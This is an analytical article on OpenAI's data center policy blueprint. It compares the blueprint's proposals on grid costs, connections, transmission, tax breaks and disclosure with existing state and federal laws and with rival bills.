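In its Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require every developer to do much of what OpenAI has promised for its own future campuses. It also asks for several things that would help it build faster.

OpenAI's earlier proposals focused mainly on speed. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI Economic Zones for data center permitting* describes zones where states would approve data centers and power plants faster and some of the computing power would go to local users. In September, OpenAI (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Most of that was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output. The company has also asked for faster reviews under federal clean air, clean water and environmental assessment laws, according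 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout*. The new blueprint gives much more attention to people who live near data centers.

| Proposal | Who would act | Existing law, for comparison | Blueprint compared with that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large users pay their costs and give security | State utility commissions | Oregon's POWER Act | Similar |
| Easier connections for flexible campuses | Utilities and their regulators | Texas Senate Bill 6 | Offers a reward where Texas imposes a duty |
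| Faster transmission upgrades | Congress | States approve most new lines | Further |
| Restored and expanded clean electricity incentives | Congress | 2025 cuts to wind and solar credits | Reverses the cuts |
| Limits on nondisclosure agreements | States | Georgia's exemption for development records | Further |
| Public terms and measurable duties for tax breaks | States and local governments | Virginia's investment and job thresholds | Further |
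| Reports on water, energy, noise and hiring | States and local governments | No general federal requirement | Further |

### Making large users pay

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI wants state utility commissions to require financial assurance from large electricity customers. According to Deutscher, OpenAI also wants lawmakers to make data center developers cover their electricity costs. Some states already impose both requirements.

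Oregon's POWER Act, passed in 2025, created a separate rate class for data centers and similar customers that use more than 20 megawatts. The state's utility commission must base their rates on the cost of serving them, and these customers must sign contracts of at least ten years with minimum payments. In Virginia, a new rate class for Dominion Energy customers that need 25 megawatts or more takes effect on January 1, 2027. They will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the delivery capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity. A campus that reserved 1,000 megawatts but used only 400 would pay for 850 megawatts of delivery and 600 of generation. AEP Ohio's tariff has a similar minimum for delivery but none for generation.

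On this subject, OpenAI is asking other states to match the stricter ones. A state that agreed would still have to decide whether to charge average or incremental cost for shared lines, which could change a campus's bill by tens of millions of dollars a year.

State commissions' rules also don't cover some utilities, because in most states city councils or the utilities' own boards set rates for city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Oregon's law covers only investor-owned utilities, although a cooperative serves Amazon's data centers in eastern Oregon. A developer that disliked the commission's terms could look for a site in a cooperative's territory, where a few thousand households might share the loss if the campus closed.

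A state commission cannot control the price in a regional capacity auction, which FERC oversees. Jacobs (2026), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* that no single politician or agency has the authority to keep all data center costs off consumers' bills. Jacobs thinks utilities and data center companies could do it themselves but have let many opportunities pass. Writing after a year in which FERC, grid operators and researchers had all worked on the problem, the economist Severin Borenstein argues in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that "pay your own way" isn't a simple solution.

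Even when a data center pays more than it costs to serve, other customers may not see the benefit. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of combining updated costs with old, lower sales figures when they ask for new rates. Suppose a utility's costs rise from $2 billion to $2.25 billion a year while a new data center lifts its sales from 20 TWh to 25 TWh. Using the old sales figure would set the average rate at 11.25 cents per kWh instead of 9 cents.

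| Figures used to set the rate | Charge per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Old costs, old sales | 10 cents |
| New costs, new sales | 9 cents |
| New costs, old sales | 11.25 cents |

If the commission accepted the last combination, the utility would collect about $560 million a year more than its costs until the next rate case, and household bills would rise when they should fall. Some states require utilities to refund such a surplus. Commissions could prevent the surplus by using the same year for both figures, but no such rule appears in the published accounts of the blueprint. OpenAI has a direct interest in asking for one, because it would pay the inflated rate too.

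### Connecting flexible campuses sooner

OpenAI wants governments to make it easier for data center campuses to connect to the grid if they can use less power when electricity is short. Deutscher adds that OpenAI wants incentives for AI companies that reduce their demand when the grid is most stressed.

Texas has relied more on mandates. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power in an emergency, when the grid operator would otherwise black out homes. They must also pay at least $100,000 for a study, show that they control their site and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. For less severe shortages, the law provides for a service that pays large users to cut demand. The legislature also gave the state commission until the end of 2026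 to revise how it divides transmission costs.

The Texas approach has an advantage for households because it doesn't depend on developers agreeing to be flexible. OpenAI's approach could bring larger and earlier cuts in electricity use if companies compete to offer them in return for speed. A state could combine the two by requiring every campus to shut down before homes lose power and giving priority to campuses that can do more.

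Federal officials have proposed or ordered similar changes. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider regulating how customers above 20 megawatts connect to the interstate transmission system. Under his proposal, these customers would pay for all the upgrades assigned to them, and those that agreed to power cuts would get faster connection studies. State regulators objected that connecting retail customers is their job. In December 2025, FERC also ordered PJM to offer new types of transmission service to data centers built beside power plants, including an interruptible service that lets them start operating before the grid has enough capacity to serve them at all times.

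Connecting a flexible data center campus early delays nobody if it needs no new power line. But if the campus takes the last spare capacity in the area, a factory that can't pause production may have to wait for a new substation. A rule on faster connections should therefore specify what happens to customers who applied earlier.

### What OpenAI wants from Congress

OpenAI asks Congress to speed up transmission upgrades. A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline can get approval from FERC, but a transmission developer usually needs permission from every state the line crosses. A state may see little reason to approve a line that carries power between two other states. FERC can overrule a state only inside corridors that the Energy Department has designated as nationally important.

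OpenAI's earlier ideas included a "National Transmission Highway Act", according to the headline of a Data Center Dynamics article. More transmission lines would let cheaper power reach other customers, but they would also cost billions of dollars. Even if Congress sped up construction, households could still pay most of the bill, depending on which customers FERC charges for the lines. Faster approval would also give landowners along the route, who may live hundreds of miles from the data center, less time to object.

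The tax proposal would reverse part of a law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026 to keep the ordinary deadline for completion. One that starts now gets the credit only if it is operating by the end of 2027, which is hard for a large wind farm. Batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal plants can still qualify if they start construction by 2033, after which their credits phase out. They are subject to restrictions on Chinese and certain other foreign suppliers.

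For wind and solar, the credit was worth about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years if the builder met wage and training rules. OpenAI's Georgia campus would use about 14 TWh a year if it ran at half its maximum on average. Producing that much power from new plants with the full credit would cost the federal government about $420 million a year:

14 billion kWh × $0.03 = $420 million

The owner of the power plant gets the credit and can pass some of it on to buyers through a lower price. OpenAI could then truthfully say it had paid the full price of its electricity, although taxpayers had covered part of the production cost. The case for the credit is that the plants would add supply and hold down prices for everyone, and any company could use them. That case is strongest for plants that run when the grid is short of power. More solar power, for example, does little to reduce households'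 capacity costs if demand peaks before sunrise in January.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements with developers. E&E News' *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* describes an early draft that covered water supplies as well as electricity prices and the grid. The pledge companies signed in March has no commitment on water, so OpenAI's call for public reports on water goes beyond what it accepted at the White House. In July the pledge passed 200 signatories, including 55 utilities and the governors of 23 states, according to Independent Women's *Our Sputnik Moment* (2026).

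### Secrecy, tax breaks and public reports

Deutscher reports that OpenAI wants lawmakers to limit developers' use of nondisclosure agreements, and EconoTimes describes the proposed limits as similar to those in the compact. If the exceptions are also the same, such a law would have the compact's loophole for "competitively sensitive" information.

Florida legislators considered a more direct rule in 2026. As introduced, Senate Bill 484 proposed barring public agencies from signing agreements to keep a possible data center secret. A rule for agencies is easier to enforce than one for developers because officials can cite the law when refusing an improper request.

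Officials can keep a project quiet even without a nondisclosure agreement. Georgia's public records law lets the state's economic development department withhold documents about a project until the company has made a binding commitment. Unless a state also changes exemptions like this one, a ban on nondisclosure agreements would allow officials to speak without requiring them to. Residents of Effingham County wanted to know about OpenAI's campus before their officials committed the land. A law would need to set a disclosure deadline to guarantee them that notice.

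The blueprint calls for tax incentives to have public terms, measurable commitments and clawbacks. Virginia's legislative auditor estimated that one such incentive, the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or about $280 per household. A company generally qualified by investing at least $150 million and creating 50 jobs that paid well above the average local wage, with lower thresholds in poorer areas.

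Those conditions are measurable, but they don't grow with the size of the tax break. A company that bought $10 billion of equipment could owe the state the same 50 jobs as one that bought $150 million. An equipment exemption can also cost far more than a government expected, because AI chips make up most of the cost of a modern campus and need replacing every few years. OpenAI's hardware upgrades would therefore increase the cost of an exemption as well as the number of jobs. A state could limit that cost by capping the total exemption for each campus.

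Accounting rules already require state and local governments to report how much revenue they lose through tax abatements, usually as a total for each program. Publishing the terms of each deal would give more detail, and would be most useful before officials vote. In Pike County, where OpenAI will be a tenant, the commissioners approved SB Energy's term sheet on the day the lawyers finished it.

The request for public reports on water, energy, noise and hiring would apply to the whole industry. The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have made data centers report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, citing concern about how rigid requirements would affect businesses. OpenAI's support for public reporting could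 make such a bill harder to oppose on those grounds.

Better data would also help settle the argument over bills. *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) reports that it is difficult to determine how much residential customers benefit from data centers and how much they pay for that benefit. To work this out, researchers would need not only figures on each site's electricity use but also the prices in the special contracts that utilities often keep confidential.

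Finally, the blueprint asks developers to publish purchasing plans early so that local suppliers can compete, and it asks employers to use hiring forecasts to plan training. Both would cost OpenAI little. Publishing the plans early matters because an electrical contractor in a county of 27,000 people needs time to hire, borrow and find partners before it can bid on a $50 million job.

### Moratoriums, local vetoes and gas plants

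Neither Deutscher nor EconoTimes mentions a proposal for a moratorium, a local veto, limits on gas plants or compensation for higher market prices. OpenAI has publicly opposed a moratorium. In his pre-election memo, Lehane warned that with one, the country could lose its lead over China for lack of computing power.

Stanciuc reports that the memo cites polls in which 66% of voters supported continued AI development, most of them with stronger safeguards, and 24% favored a pause. This is compatible with the October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, since a person can want AI to improve and still want a year without construction nearby. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI construction was raising household bills. Even if that finding is correct, data centers have raised capacity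 costs in PJM.

VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI planned to propose state legislation that would give people a meaningful say in how projects are built and what benefits they receive. Lehane told them that communities "should hold companies responsible and accountable". Unlike Grove City's public vote, the proposal as described would not let residents decide whether a project is built.

A federal override of local rules would be a bigger change. The blueprint proposes federal, state and local action, which suggests that OpenAI expects all three levels to keep a role, although building transmission faster could mean overruling states on power lines. In December 2025 Trump ordered advisers to draft a law that would override many state rules on AI, but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to protect state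 and local authorities' ability to regulate data centers according to their communities' needs.

The blueprint's omission of gas plants matters because its other proposals could affect how many of these plants developers build. Easier grid connections, new transmission, and tax credits for clean power would make the grid more attractive relative to an on-site plant. Stricter payment rules could do the opposite if they applied only to utility customers. A developer might then build its own gas plant to avoid the tariff, exposing nearby residents to the exhaust.

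### Rival proposals in Congress and the states

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the most restrictive federal proposal, a bill that would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress put safeguards in place. Trump criticized New York Governor Kathy Hochul's data center moratorium, calling data centers "Money Machines" for the states that host them. Independent Women, a conservative advocacy group, agrees with Trump that a state with a moratorium only sends the jobs elsewhere. That may be true for a single state, but the argument is weaker against a national moratorium because developers would have to leave the country to avoid it.

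A moratorium would prevent new costs while it lasted and give commissions time to write tariffs before utilities signed contracts on weaker terms, as AEP Ohio did for 12,219 megawatts. It wouldn't undo contracts already in force, and it would do little to lower bills where spare capacity lets a new customer share the fixed costs.

The GRID Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would instead require new data centers to get their power from sources separate from the grid. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would encourage this by exempting fully separate power systems from federal utility regulation. These proposals are appealing because a campus with no grid connection needs no new utility lines and can't leave the utility with unpaid debts.

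Rissman and Gimon (2026), in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, argue that this independence from the grid will raise costs for homes and businesses because the plants burn so much gas. Developers in Texas alone plan roughly 40 gigawatts of gas plants that would serve only data centers. If all of those plants opened, ran around the clock and turned half of the fuel's energy into electricity, they would burn about 6.3 billion cubic feet a day, or around 7% of current US gas consumption. That much extra demand could raise the price of gas for both heating and electricity. Households would pay that increase, while the data centers would not help cover the fixed costs of the grid.

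Some companies are already choosing to leave the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data center in West Texas, about 30 miles from a roughly 2-gigawatt project by Microsoft and Chevron. The Amazon project would probably be the country's largest single source of carbon pollution if fully built. Pomerantz, a critic of utilities, proposes that governments offer data centers faster grid access if they operate and pay in ways that benefit all ratepayers. This is close to the bargain in OpenAI's blueprint, but it goes further than requiring a campus to cover its own costs, which would only protect other customers from losses.

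Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins. Democrats won both chambers after campaigning for limits on construction, Deutscher reports. That makes the stricter bills more likely to get a hearing, but Trump can still veto them. State legislatures can act sooner, and the new governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio all promised during their campaigns to pause new permits.

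### Utilities and the data center industry

Utilities generally like large-load tariffs, and AEP Ohio asked for its own. A minimum bill gives utilities steady revenue and helps them justify new investment. But they are likely to resist rules that reduce what they build. Pomerantz expects them to oppose the bargain over faster grid access at least as strongly as developers do, because a flexible campus can leave utilities with fewer power plants to earn a return on.

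Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026) goes further and blames the whole system of utility regulation for rewarding inefficient construction. The advocacy group reports that utilities requested a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, and it proposes public ownership of more of the power system. The published accounts of OpenAI's blueprint describe no measure that would change how utilities earn their profits. Without such a change, a data center could pay all of its costs while the utility still built more than anyone needed.

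The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, says its members are willing to pay the full cost of their service, but it has argued against rules that apply to data centers and not to other large users. A threshold based on size would meet that objection, and EconoTimes describes OpenAI's request as covering "large electricity customers". That wording would also include steel mills and chip factories, whose owners may be less able than an AI company to post security for a 14-year contract.

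### What OpenAI would gain from common rules

If only OpenAI posts full security, it pays a cost its rivals can avoid. The letter of credit in the earlier example would cost about $74 million a year, or roughly $5 for each megawatt-hour the Georgia campus would use at half its maximum power. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that disadvantage and protect residents near all their data centers.

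It wouldn't fully remove the disadvantage. Under terms like AEP Ohio's, a company with a high credit rating and very large cash reserves doesn't have to post collateral, so Google or Microsoft might pay nothing for it while OpenAI pays a bank to provide it. OpenAI's support for financial assurance is more persuasive because the rule could cost OpenAI more than its strongest competitors.

OpenAI could recover much of that cost by connecting its data centers sooner. Study fees and security requirements would discourage speculative requests, as they did in Ohio. That would shorten the wait for developers that are serious about building and make households less likely to pay for power plants that nobody needs. By the earlier estimate, if common rules got a one-gigawatt campus connected even three months sooner, OpenAI would save about $1 billion in idle equipment.

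They could also give legislators an alternative to a ban. Sataua notes that OpenAI's growth depends on putting enormous facilities in towns where people increasingly ask what they stand to gain or lose. A governor who has promised to pause permits until better protections exist could sign a law like the one OpenAI proposes, which would give residents enforceable rules, and then end the pause, allowing OpenAI to get its permits.

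The two interests would diverge if a state barred towns from setting stricter standards than its own. Suppose a law limited data center noise to 55 decibels at the nearest home and allowed no lower local limit. OpenAI could use one design across the state, but a town that wanted 45 decibels at night could not require it. If the law instead let towns set lower limits, they could keep their stricter rules, and the 55-decibel limit would still protect places with no noise ordinance.
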